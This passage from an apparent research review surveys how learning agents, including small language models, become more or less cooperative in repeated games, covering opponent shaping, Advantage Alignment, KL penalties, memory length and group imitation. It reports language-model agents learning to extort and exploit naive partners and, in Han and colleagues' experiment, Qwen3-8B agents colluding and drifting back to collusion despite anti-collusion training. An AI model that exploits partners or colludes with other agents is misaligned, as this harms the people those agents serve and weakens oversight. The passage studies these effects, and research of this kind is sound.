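- In one, the agents trained only with other learners and never met the fixed strategies.
- In the other, the agents still met both kinds of partner, but the researchers told them at the start of each episode whether the partner was a learner, and gave them a fixed partner's exact probabilities.

The first change removed any need to adapt to different partners. The second kept the same partners, but the agents no longer had to work out from a partner's moves how to respond to it. An agent that doesn't respond to what its partner does can't be extorted, so its partner has no reason to learn reciprocity. The label identified which partners were learners but not how they would play, so this result doesn't contradict the economic theory, in which seeing a partner's preferences helps cooperation.

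Weis and colleagues also tested the explanation one step at a time, using predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new opponent during the episode and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them together. Each drew more cooperation from the other during an episode, and further training made both more cooperative from one episode to the next.

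The extortioner in the second step scored roughly 0.9 points a round, which was more than its victim scored but slightly less than the 1 point it would have scored under mutual cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. The A2C extortioners earned about 1.25 points a round from their frozen partner. When two of them trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs then went back to defecting, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The pairs may also have gone back to defecting because they no longer met the random strategies, which had given the original agents a reason to keep adapting. In the mixed population, where those strategies were always present, A2C agents ended up cooperating.

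If that explanation is right, a developer could lose cooperation by narrowing the range of partners an agent trains with, even if the partners removed were uncooperative. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they adapt to their prompts and train on very varied data. The networks in their experiments were tiny by comparison and played only the prisoner's dilemma.

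### A small language model as shaper

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested opponent shaping on gemma-2-2b-it, the language model with about two billion parameters that Tennant and colleagues had trained on moral rewards. In each game, the model chose between two actions by producing a single letter.

The ShapeLLM method follows M-FOS and Shaper. The partner was a naive learner that saw the rules and the last round, and it updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes. It updated its weights only after five episodes, so it could learn how its moves affected its partner's later behaviour.

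The researchers tried five games. In matching pennies, one player wins what the other loses. In Chicken, if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3, but if both go straight, each loses 5. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and two players who hunt hare get 1 each. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

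| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector scored 4. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection. The shaper scored close to the maximum of 4 because its partner cooperated while the shaper defected. This was more than the shaper could have scored through extortion. The partner would have scored ten times as much by always defecting.

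The shaper reached this point in stages. It began by cooperating often, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again. It did about equally well against partners that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though it took longer to get the least cooperative ones to cooperate.

The shaper's extra information does not explain these results. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both learners still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

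The partner's payoff of 0.10 would probably not last, though. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured it after training had stopped, when the partner could no longer adapt to its losses. A selfish learner that always cooperates with a near-constant defector would earn more by defecting, so further training should eventually change its behaviour. This might take a long time, because training provides little information about the payoff from defecting when a model almost always produces the letter for "cooperate".

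Shaping helped both players in the Stag Hunt. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. With a shaper, both players ended up hunting stag in every run. The shaper was as selfish as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner.

The result of shaping depends heavily on the form of the shaper's preference. The bonus made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome in that game, and the shaper led its partner to cooperate. Two naive learners in the same game still defected, so the bonus was not enough without shaping.

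Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to a social preference of w = 1. The shaper then cooperated while its partner defected. In the small repeated games, selfish learners similarly exploited players who cared only about the total payoff. The bonus instead rewards only mutual cooperation, so the shaper still does better by defecting against a partner that defects.

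### One learning rule, different partners

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found that a shaper's behaviour, like a naive learner's, depends on its partner. They trained a second network to produce the agent's strategy updates instead of writing a formula for them. The network used only the agent's own payoffs and what the agent had seen in play. At first, 40% of the agent's training partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later rounds of training added opponents built to exploit it.

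In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of rounds. After 50 matches, the agent was exploiting the naive learner, which cooperated in 92.9% of rounds while the agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When the agent played a copy of itself, with the same selfish learning rule, the two cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

The researchers then restarted the naive learner's training with the agent frozen at its final strategy. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, because its earlier cooperation had come from how the agent's strategy changed over time. The final strategy alone shows little that could teach a partner to cooperate, and a test with frozen agents would miss the shaping.

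A shaper's behavior also depends on the partners it trains with. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners did about as badly with copies of themselves as naive learners did. A version of M-FOS that also trained with learners of its own kind came close to full cooperation from the first match. In Chicken, the M-FOS and Shaper agents trained on naive learners kept going straight. Lee and colleagues' agent didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and Shaper had learned mainly how to exploit.

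There is fairly strong evidence that a learner's cooperativeness in matrix games depends on which agents learn alongside it. The effect is large, can make the learner more or less cooperative, and appears with several methods and in a small language model. It is less clear how often it would occur outside matrix games.

Shaping works less consistently in richer games. LOLA raised cooperation in Coins, and according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS led a naive partner to cooperate there. But Lee and colleagues' method failed to shape its partners in Coins. Its updates were almost the same as an ordinary learner's, probably because the version built for that game could only rescale such updates. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence a partner's beliefs instead of its parameters. This can improve behaviour in controlled games with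 mixed motives, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depend heavily on technical details of training. Advantage Alignment, another shaping method, can handle more than two agents and partial information, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

Many of these experiments also give the shaper unusual access to its partner. The basic version of LOLA uses the partner's parameters, and in matrix games M-FOS has access to the partner's strategy. Lee and colleagues' agent and ShapeLLM's shaper need neither when they play, but both need a lot of practice. ShapeLLM's shaper learns during a long training run alongside its partner, while Lee and colleagues' agent first trains against partners that start afresh many times. An outsider would rarely get that much practice with a company's deployed model.

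Nearly all the experiments also involve just two agents, so the partner learns only from its games with the shaper. A deployed model that continues to train would more likely learn from many users and other agents at once, so a single shaper would have little influence on each update. This resembles the position of altruists in the economic theory whose partners learn from the average of all their encounters. Shaping should matter most where two agents interact repeatedly and train on the results, or where one widely used agent supplies much of the other's experience.

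## Training language models against each other

Unlike the learners in the earlier sections, language models enter a social dilemma with habits learned from human writing and from later training in following instructions. Many of them cooperate before anyone trains them on a game. In a paper first published in November 2025, Piche and colleagues studied whether this cooperation survives when a model plays copies of itself and learns from its own payoff.

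In experiments by Tennant and colleagues and by Garcia Segura and colleagues, selfish copies of one small model, Gemma-2-2b, had already learned to defect against each other. Piche and colleagues used models with four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and added two games in which greed is less obvious than an explicit choice to defect.

### Three games

The simplest of the three games is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The researchers never named the game in the prompt and called the actions A and B, because the models' training data probably included material about the prisoner's dilemma.

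*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much such wording matters. When the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs were. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mixture of the two actions. Neutral labels therefore give a better idea of how a model responds to payoffs. They probably also lower the rate of cooperation before training, so that rate might have had more room to fall in a model trained with the familiar labels.

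In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants, without knowing the other's claim. If the claims for an item add up to more than ten, the players split it in proportion to their claims.

Suppose Alice values books at 10 and everything else at 1, while Bob values hats at 10 and everything else at 1. If Alice takes the books, Bob takes the hats and they share the balls, each gets 105 points. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, which is worth 60.

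Trust-and-Split adds hidden information and a chance to talk. Each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Since neither can see the other's hand, they have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each sends one message, then both make their claims. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so they can respond to a lie or a greedy claim.

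The player with the losing hand faces the dilemma. If both players claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser. If the loser claims nothing, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50. Stanley and colleagues estimated that people give a stranger's gain about one ninth the weight of their own. Even someone with that little concern for the other player would give up the coins, because one ninth of 50 is more than 5.

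The table shows each player's average earnings per round. The figures for the two splitting games follow from the rules if all permitted combinations of values are equally likely.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both are greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 |

### Self-play on each agent's own payoff

Piche and colleagues trained the models with a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. They ran groups of ten-round games that started from the same random values. For each move, they added up what the player earned from that round on, counting later rounds slightly less. If the sum was higher than the average for the same round in the other games of the group, training made the move more likely. They updated only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to each model's weights.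 A run took about six hours on one graphics processor for the prisoner's dilemma and about 48 hours for Trust-and-Split.

The same weights played both sides, but each side was still a naive learner because training credited each move only with the payoff of the player who made it. When both sides shifted towards defection, payoffs fell in every game in the group. Training compared each game with the others, so this shared drop did not count against any particular move.

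In the prisoner's dilemma, every model drifted down to the greedy payoff. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff and then collapsed back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play, so training did not destroy any earlier cooperation.

By the end of training, the agents in Split No-Comm made the highest possible claim for every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other what hands they had and then claimed all the coins. Their honesty is weak evidence of goodwill, because an agent gains nothing by lying to a partner that claims everything.

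The models' defection probably wasn't caused by anticipating the end of the game, since Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of a fixed length and games that ended at random. Training also gave each move credit for payoffs in later rounds, so retaliation could discourage defection, but only if the partner actually retaliated.

A language model that mainly cooperates regardless of what the other player does, like the unconditional cooperators in the small repeated games, gives a copy of itself little incentive to cooperate back. If that is what happened here, the problem was that the models reciprocated too little at the start.

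### How Advantage Alignment works

Opponent shaping can correct for this, but the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, the shaping method mentioned in the last section. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own payoff and chooses an action more often the higher the payoff it expects from it.

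A player's advantage in a round is how much better its outcome is, given the moves in that round, than it could have expected beforehand. A naive learner makes a move more likely if its own advantage is positive. Under the two assumptions, an agent can also gain by influencing what its partner expects. If the partner has just helped the agent, the agent can treat the partner well, which makes the helpful action worth more to the partner, who will then choose it more often. If the partner's action was harmful, the agent can make it worth less by treating the partner badly.

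The update turns this into a formula. In round t, the agent's move gets the credit

A1(t) + β × γ × A2(t) × S(t),

where S(t) = γ × A1(t − 1) + γ² × A1(t − 2) + …

Here A1 is the agent's advantage and A2 is the partner's. The naive learner's credit is A1(t) alone, and the rest of the formula is the alignment term. S(t) adds up the agent's past advantages, so it is positive if the agent has done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. The discount factor γ makes older rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the alignment term.

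Two rounds of the first section's game (b = 3, c = 1) are enough to show the effect. Suppose both players still choose at random, so each expects 1 point a round and nothing they do affects later play. A player's advantage is then its payoff minus 1. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for Split No-Comm.

In round 1, both players cooperate and get 2 points, so each has an advantage of +1. In round 2, S is therefore 0.9, and the agent multiplies its partner's advantage by 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the partner cooperates again:

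- If the agent cooperates, both have an advantage of +1, and the agent's move gets 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.
- If the agent defects, its own advantage is +2 and its partner's is −2, so the move gets 2 − 1.62 = 0.38.

A naive learner would give defecting a credit of 2 and cooperating a credit of 1, but the alignment term reverses this order. The table shows how this depends on what happened in round 1 when the partner still cooperates in round 2.

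| Round 1 | Agent's advantage in round 1 | Weight on partner's advantage in round 2 | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.81 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Only the partner cooperated | +2 | +1.62 | 2.62 | −1.24 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −2 | −1.62 | −0.62 | 5.24 |
| Both defected | −1 | −0.81 | 0.19 | 3.62 |

The update favours tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round 2 if the partner cooperated in round 1 and defecting if the partner defected. If the partner defects in round 2 instead, the credits for cooperating and defecting change, but the difference between them stays the same.

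The weight in the third column works like the social preference w, except that it changes with the history of play. After mutual cooperation it is 0.81, well above the one-third threshold at which cooperation becomes worthwhile in this game. After the partner has exploited the agent, the weight is negative, so the agent gains credit by hurting its partner. The agent's objective is still its own payoff, and the weight is only a means of influencing the partner.

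The weight on the alignment term, β, can be too small or too large. In the example, with β below about 0.41, the agent would still do better by defecting after mutual cooperation. If β is too large, the alignment term can outweigh the agent's own payoff. Piche and colleagues found that agents could then raise the term by making their own advantages negative. When things have gone badly for an agent, the term rewards it for making them go badly for its partner, so two agents can both be rewarded while they harm each other. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

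Duque and colleagues prove that the alignment term leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, which they present as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. When both players always defect, every outcome is as expected, so every advantage is zero and the alignment term vanishes. The term can steer agents away from mutual defection before they reach it, but it can't get them out once both always defect.

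### Past selves as partners

Piche and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping a buffer of the agent's earlier versions, stored as adapters. In half the games, the agent's partner was drawn at random from this buffer, and in the other half it was the agent's current version. The agent therefore still meets cooperative partners after it starts to defect, and some defecting partners after it learns to cooperate. Playing against those defectors may also help preserve retaliation, which ordinary self-play stops reinforcing once nobody defects.

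Removing either component undid the result. When the researchers kept the buffer but switched off the alignment term, all their runs ended in greedy play. When they kept the alignment term but removed the buffer, cooperation collapsed in Split No-Comm. Adding the buffer to naive training made no noticeable difference. Varied partners are therefore not enough by themselves, at least when the variety consists of an agent's own past versions. (Weis and colleagues' small networks did learn to cooperate through ordinary training with varied partners, but half of their games were against fixed random strategies.)

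With both components, the language models learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, as Duque and colleagues' small recurrent networks had done. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost little to defectors after the first round. In Split No-Comm, copies of the agent earned about 86% of the reward from full cooperation.

Two greedy players already earn about 65% in this game, so that figure means the agents secured roughly 60% of the possible gain over greedy play. It is an average over eight runs, two of which stayed at the greedy payoff, so the other six must have averaged about 93%.

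The first version of the paper compares the strategy in Split No-Comm to grim trigger, which answers one defection by defecting for the rest of the game. The revised version instead shows a game in which the agent retaliated for two rounds and then went back to cooperating. Both strategies deter a selfish partner, but under grim trigger a single mistake can end cooperation permanently.

Players in Trust-and-Split have to talk, so the researchers could not write an always-cooperate or always-defect player by hand. They trained their comparison agents instead, rewarding some for their own payoff and others for the sum of both players' payoffs (a social preference of w = 1).

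| Training | Playing a copy of itself | Playing an agent trained on its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Low payoffs for both | Low payoffs for both |
| Sum of both payoffs | The highest possible payoffs for both | The greedy partner takes the maximum |
| Advantage Alignment | High payoffs for both | Almost always greedy, so hard to exploit |

Agents trained on the sum did better with each other than Advantage Alignment agents did with each other, but greedy partners exploited them. Selfish learners had similarly exploited players who cared only about the total in the small repeated games. The Advantage Alignment agents learned to claim close to ten coins with the winning hand and close to none with the losing hand, but only with partners that did the same. After they stopped learning, a new learner still could not exploit them.

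Advantage Alignment produced less consistent results than naive training, which always reached the greedy outcome. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play in each of Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm, and one of eight failed in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failing runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its text during play also stopped matching those used in the weight updates, which made the updates inaccurate. The models' language then deteriorated, and they often failed to answer in the required format. Training with Olmo, another open model, became unstable and did not settle on a usable strategy.

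To calculate the partner's advantage, the method also requires the partner's payoffs, which a deployed agent may not know. In self-play, one developer runs both sides and knows the payoffs, but they are much harder to obtain when the partner belongs to another company. Duque and colleagues made the players' values public in their own negotiation game because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners. Duque and Aghajohari also worked on the language-model study, so its results are not an independent test of the method.

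### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a simpler method, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like the starting model's. If the starting model cooperates, this penalty should slow or stop the drift towards defection.

For a single choice between two actions, one can work out where training will settle. The agent maximises

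expected payoff − λ × distance from the starting policy,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best compromise is

odds of cooperating = starting odds × e^(−g/λ),

where g is the payoff gained by defecting. A model that starts with a 0.9 probability of cooperating has starting odds of 9 to 1. In the first section's game, defecting always gains 1 point in the current round. With λ = 1, the odds fall to 9 × 0.37 = 3.3, so cooperation settles at 0.77. With λ = 0.2, they fall to 9 × 0.0067 = 0.06, and cooperation also settles at about 0.06.

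The brake therefore works only if λ is large enough compared with what the agent can gain by defecting. Here λ must be above about 0.46 to keep cooperation above one half. If a developer chose λ for tasks with small payoffs, it could have almost no effect in a negotiation with large ones.

Piche and colleagues list the settings for each game in one table and do not list the greedy runs separately. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a strength of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the two splitting games. So no penalty kept the models close to their starting policy in the prisoner's dilemma, where all of them clearly lost cooperation they had started with.

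A penalty strength of λ = 0.001 is also very weak. The researchers divided payoffs in the splitting games by 100, so the 5 points that a player with the losing hand gains by claiming all the coins become 0.05, which is 50 times λ. By the formula above, a gain of that size would reduce the odds of cooperating by a factor of e^50, a number with 22 digits. This is only a rough guide, because the penalty applies to each word or word fragment that the model produces. These experiments therefore do not show that language models become greedy despite a strong penalty.

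The best-known evidence that such a penalty helps comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used a version without messages between players. The researchers first trained a program to imitate human players, then let it search for better moves, with a penalty for departing from what the imitation would have played.

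With a weak penalty for departing from human play, the program scored about 5% higher than programs that searched without a penalty, and it predicted human moves about 6% better. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and still played much better. Staying close to human play probably helped partly because the best move in Diplomacy depends on what the other players expect, and a program that has moved far from human conventions will misjudge those expectations.

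*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended this approach to reinforcement learning. It also describes earlier work in which a program that started self-play from an imitation of human players did better against human-like opponents than one that started from scratch. These results measure playing strength and resemblance to people, not cooperation. People betray each other in Diplomacy, and a program that imitates them well will do so too.

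This kind of penalty preserves a model's starting behaviour, whether or not it is cooperative. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1 probability of cooperating and could gain 1 point by cooperating, perhaps because its partners reciprocate. With λ = 1, the strength that protected a cooperative model in the earlier example, the probability rises only to 0.23. With λ = 0.2, it rises to 0.94.

The protection also depends on which model counts as the starting policy. Many developers train a model in several stages. If each stage uses the previous stage's model as its new reference, the drift resumes each time. With λ = 1 in the example, cooperation would fall from 0.9 to 0.77, then to 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, though no single stage would lower it by more than about 0.24.

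Trainers usually measure the distance on what the model does during training, so the penalty also does little to preserve behavior in situations that rarely come up. If two copies cooperate in every round, they seldom reach a situation that calls for retaliation, and a model could lose its readiness to retaliate with almost no effect on its score.

### How much the reward explains

A sceptic could say that the models unsurprisingly became greedy because the researchers trained them to be. Piche and colleagues rewarded the models only for points, told them in the prompt to maximise their own total, and used little or no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Sandholm and Crites had seen much the same with far simpler learners three decades earlier.

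This explains why the models became selfish, but not why their scores in the prisoner's dilemma fell when the researchers were rewarding those scores. Advantage Alignment used the same games and payoffs, and most of its runs ended with higher scores. So the outcome depends heavily on whether learning accounts for the partner's response, not on the payoffs alone.

The sceptic's point limits how far the experiments apply to commercial models. Developers reward those models for many things besides points in a game, and Tennant and colleagues found that a moral reward largely preserved cooperation when two copies of a model trained together. But Piche and colleagues' runs show that cooperative habits from earlier training do not last without a reward that supports them. In the prisoner's dilemma, they disappeared in every model family.

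Changing the reward can also make models more helpful to each other, but not reliably. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave two agents a task where each must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can work on a small question for a reward, or give that up and pay to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents end up with their best safe option.

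Malenfant trained open models by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and put some through imitation and then reinforcement learning. The models imitated scripted games in which the agents looked up the danger, warned each other and heeded the warnings. The reinforcement learning mostly rewarded matching the scripted actions. These runs show what training a model's weights can and cannot teach it. They do not repeat Piche and colleagues' experiment, since the reward was not the agent's own payoff, and the change was intended, so it does not count as drift.

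SmolLM3-3B improved the most. Its team success rate rose from 0.9% to 64.7% after imitation, and adding reinforcement left the average unchanged but made the runs much more alike. Reinforcement alone barely changed the rate, presumably because the model almost never helped at the start, so there was little helpful behavior to reinforce.

Other models learned only part of the behaviour. Qwen3-0.6B increased how often it looked up its partner's danger from 0.4% to 74.5% of cases, but the information reached the partner and led to the right choice in only 6% of cases, and team success stayed below 1%. OLMo-7B, by contrast, already looked up the danger 77% of the time but rarely passed the information on in a useful form. Imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning raised its team success from 1.2% to 38.8%.

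Larger models did not always get better results. Qwen3.6-27B remained at 0.9% after imitation. OLMo3.1-32B's team score rose from 27.3% to about 36%, but its agents passed on useful information no more often than before, so the higher score did not mean they had become more helpful.

Malenfant did not train any model's weights on its own payoff in this game, but the payoffs indicate that an agent trained this way would gain by looking up its partner's danger only if its partner did the same more than 90% of the time. If both agents look up the danger for each other and use the warnings correctly, each gets 0.55. If only one agent looks up the other's danger, it loses 0.10 and the other gets 0.50. If neither does, each gets 0.35.

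Before training, none of the fourteen open models did so in more than 78% of cases. A naive learner paired with any of them would therefore learn to stop helping. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the commercial models Malenfant tested, did so every time, so a naive learner paired with it would learn to help. If two copies of a model trained together in this game, selfish learning could either strengthen or end their cooperation, depending on how cooperative the model was at the start.

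## Drift without weight changes: memory, imitation and selection among language models

A language model with frozen weights can still become more or less cooperative, because an agent's prompt often contains a record of its past games, reports of what other agents did or advice from agents that scored well. The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained learned to adapt to a partner during an episode, and large language models can do something similar without any training on the game. A population can also become more or less cooperative when users switch from one frozen model to another.

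### How a longer memory changes play

In their main runs, Liu and colleagues had seven open models write out their reasoning before each move. They told the agents that they would keep meeting the same partners, that another round was 99% likely and that they should maximise their long-run total. One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. These were the others:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three get an equal share. Each ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a player gets back only half of its own contribution.
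- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower amount, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher one. The pair does best if both claim 5, but each gains by going one below the other.
- In the trust game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. One of them can get 20 by defecting alone, which leaves the other with nothing.

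For the first two rounds, an agent with an 80-round memory sees what an agent with a two-round memory sees, except that the memory length in its prompt is different. Most of the difference between the two therefore probably develops during the game, as the longer record fills up.

The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the most telling combinations.

| Model and game | Written reasoning | 1 round remembered | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
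|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 99 | 97 | 59 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes or no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | Yes | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | Yes | 83 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | No | 84 | 91 | 22 | 2 |
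| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | Yes | 0 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model is immune in every game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could remember at least one round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game when it could remember 80. Chance also matters more when memories are long. In the public goods game, the standard deviation across Llama-4-Scout's three runs was 0.2 percentage points when it remembered two rounds and 24 points when it remembered 80.

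### Why old defections matter

In Liu and colleagues' explanation, a model can occasionally defect because it chooses its words partly at random. Its partner retaliates, and both moves go into the record. Agents that remember two rounds can no longer see this exchange after two rounds of cooperation, but if they remember 80, it stays in the prompt for 80 rounds, along with any further retaliation, and the model tends to continue the pattern there. A short memory therefore has much the same effect as the forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat.

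Examples of Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the trust game fit this account. When it remembered two rounds, it tried cooperating after a defection to break the pattern. When it remembered 80, it wrote in round 256 that its partner always defected, and it chose to keep defecting too.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. In one test, described in the first section, they replaced remembered rounds with invented ones to separate the effect of a memory's content from the effect of its length. When they invented 78 of the 80 rounds, all five models they tested in the trust game became much more cooperative, and the recovery was smaller when they left in more real rounds. A long prompt alone was therefore not enough to stop cooperation.

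They also paired an agent that remembered two rounds with a copy that remembered 80. In the trust game, the long-memory copy cooperated less than the short-memory copy in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory copy cooperated in 32% of rounds and the long-memory copy in 4%. When both copies had the short memory, they cooperated in 45% of rounds, so the partner's long memory also made the short-memory copy less cooperative.

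Another test counted words in about 378,000 samples of the models' reasoning. Words about risk, betrayal and punishment were about as common with 80 remembered rounds as with two, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Words about the future made up a larger share of the reasoning in settings where cooperation persisted. These counts can't establish what caused the change, because choosing to defect could itself lead a model to write less about mutual benefit.

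To test the cause more directly, the researchers trained an adapter for Mistral-7B on reasoning about the public goods game. They chose examples for their forward-looking reasoning, regardless of the final move. With 80 rounds in memory, cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. At some other memory lengths, between an eighth and a quarter of the traveler's dilemma runs still collapsed into defection.

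This training used only the public goods game, so the model can't have just memorised which label to choose. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so it may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to look ahead. As in the ten-round test, two copies that always cooperate would score the same as two copies that reciprocate.

Written reasoning also seems to speed up the decline in some cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that lists past defections can more easily justify retaliating. The difference was largest in Llama-3.3-70B's trust games, where, when the model remembered 80 rounds, cooperation was 93 percentage points lower with reasoning than without. But cooperation fell about as far without reasoning in both GPT-OSS models, and Gemma-3-12B contributed in the public goods game mainly when it reasoned.

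Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time with three rounds in memory, but never with two or five. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game dropped to 61% at the same memory length. Something other than memory may have differed in those runs.

### Imitation in groups of eight

The eight agents in Han and colleagues' collusion experiment shared a record of everyone's choices and rewards, so they could learn from one another's success. Each agent started with the same capital. If enough agents colluded, everyone's capital grew by 20%, including that of agents who had not colluded. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% of their capital and the others kept what they had.

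Suppose collusion succeeds only if at least four agents take part. If exactly three others collude, an agent gains 20% by joining them. If fewer than three do, it loses 20% by joining. If four or more do, it gains 20% whether or not it joins. A selfish agent should therefore collude if it thinks exactly three others are more likely to collude than fewer than three. After one successful round, failure looks unlikely, so colluding seems almost free of risk.

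Before the games, the researchers trained the model, Qwen3-8B, against collusion in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that Piche and colleagues adapted for their games. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The rates then rose again over the three rounds.

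In one example with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two agents that had at first been cautious and declined cited the five earlier colluders when they joined.

If each agent independently chose to collude at the average rate, an untrained group would succeed in the first round about 98% of the time, a group trained with DPO 78% and a group trained with GRPO 31%. Training therefore makes an early failure more likely, and when success required six or eight colluders, such failures often brought collusion close to zero by the last round.

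The size of the reward mattered less than the number of colluders required. When collusion required six agents, the untrained agents colluded more over time only in the version where the possible gain was four times the possible loss.

But the evidence is thin. The three starting rates exactly match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, which is one decision by each of eight agents in seven scenarios. Three rounds are also too few to show where a group would settle. The training was light, using 350 decisions and changing only a small adapter, so a commercial model's safety training might hold up better or worse.

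Whether the agents became less cooperative is also debatable. In the sample prompt, colluding means investing in a shared pool, and after a success the agents see the message "cooperation succeeded". Nobody outside the group loses anything in the game. Refusing to collude is only one social disposition, and agents can lose it while becoming more cooperative with each other.

### Giving way to the majority

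Han and colleagues also had eight agents bargain over a number, such as a city's nighttime noise limit. Some represented bar owners who wanted a higher limit, and the rest represented residents who wanted a lower one. In each of six rounds, every agent proposed a value, gave reasons and scored the other proposals. The number then moved according to the proposals, and those with higher scores had more influence.

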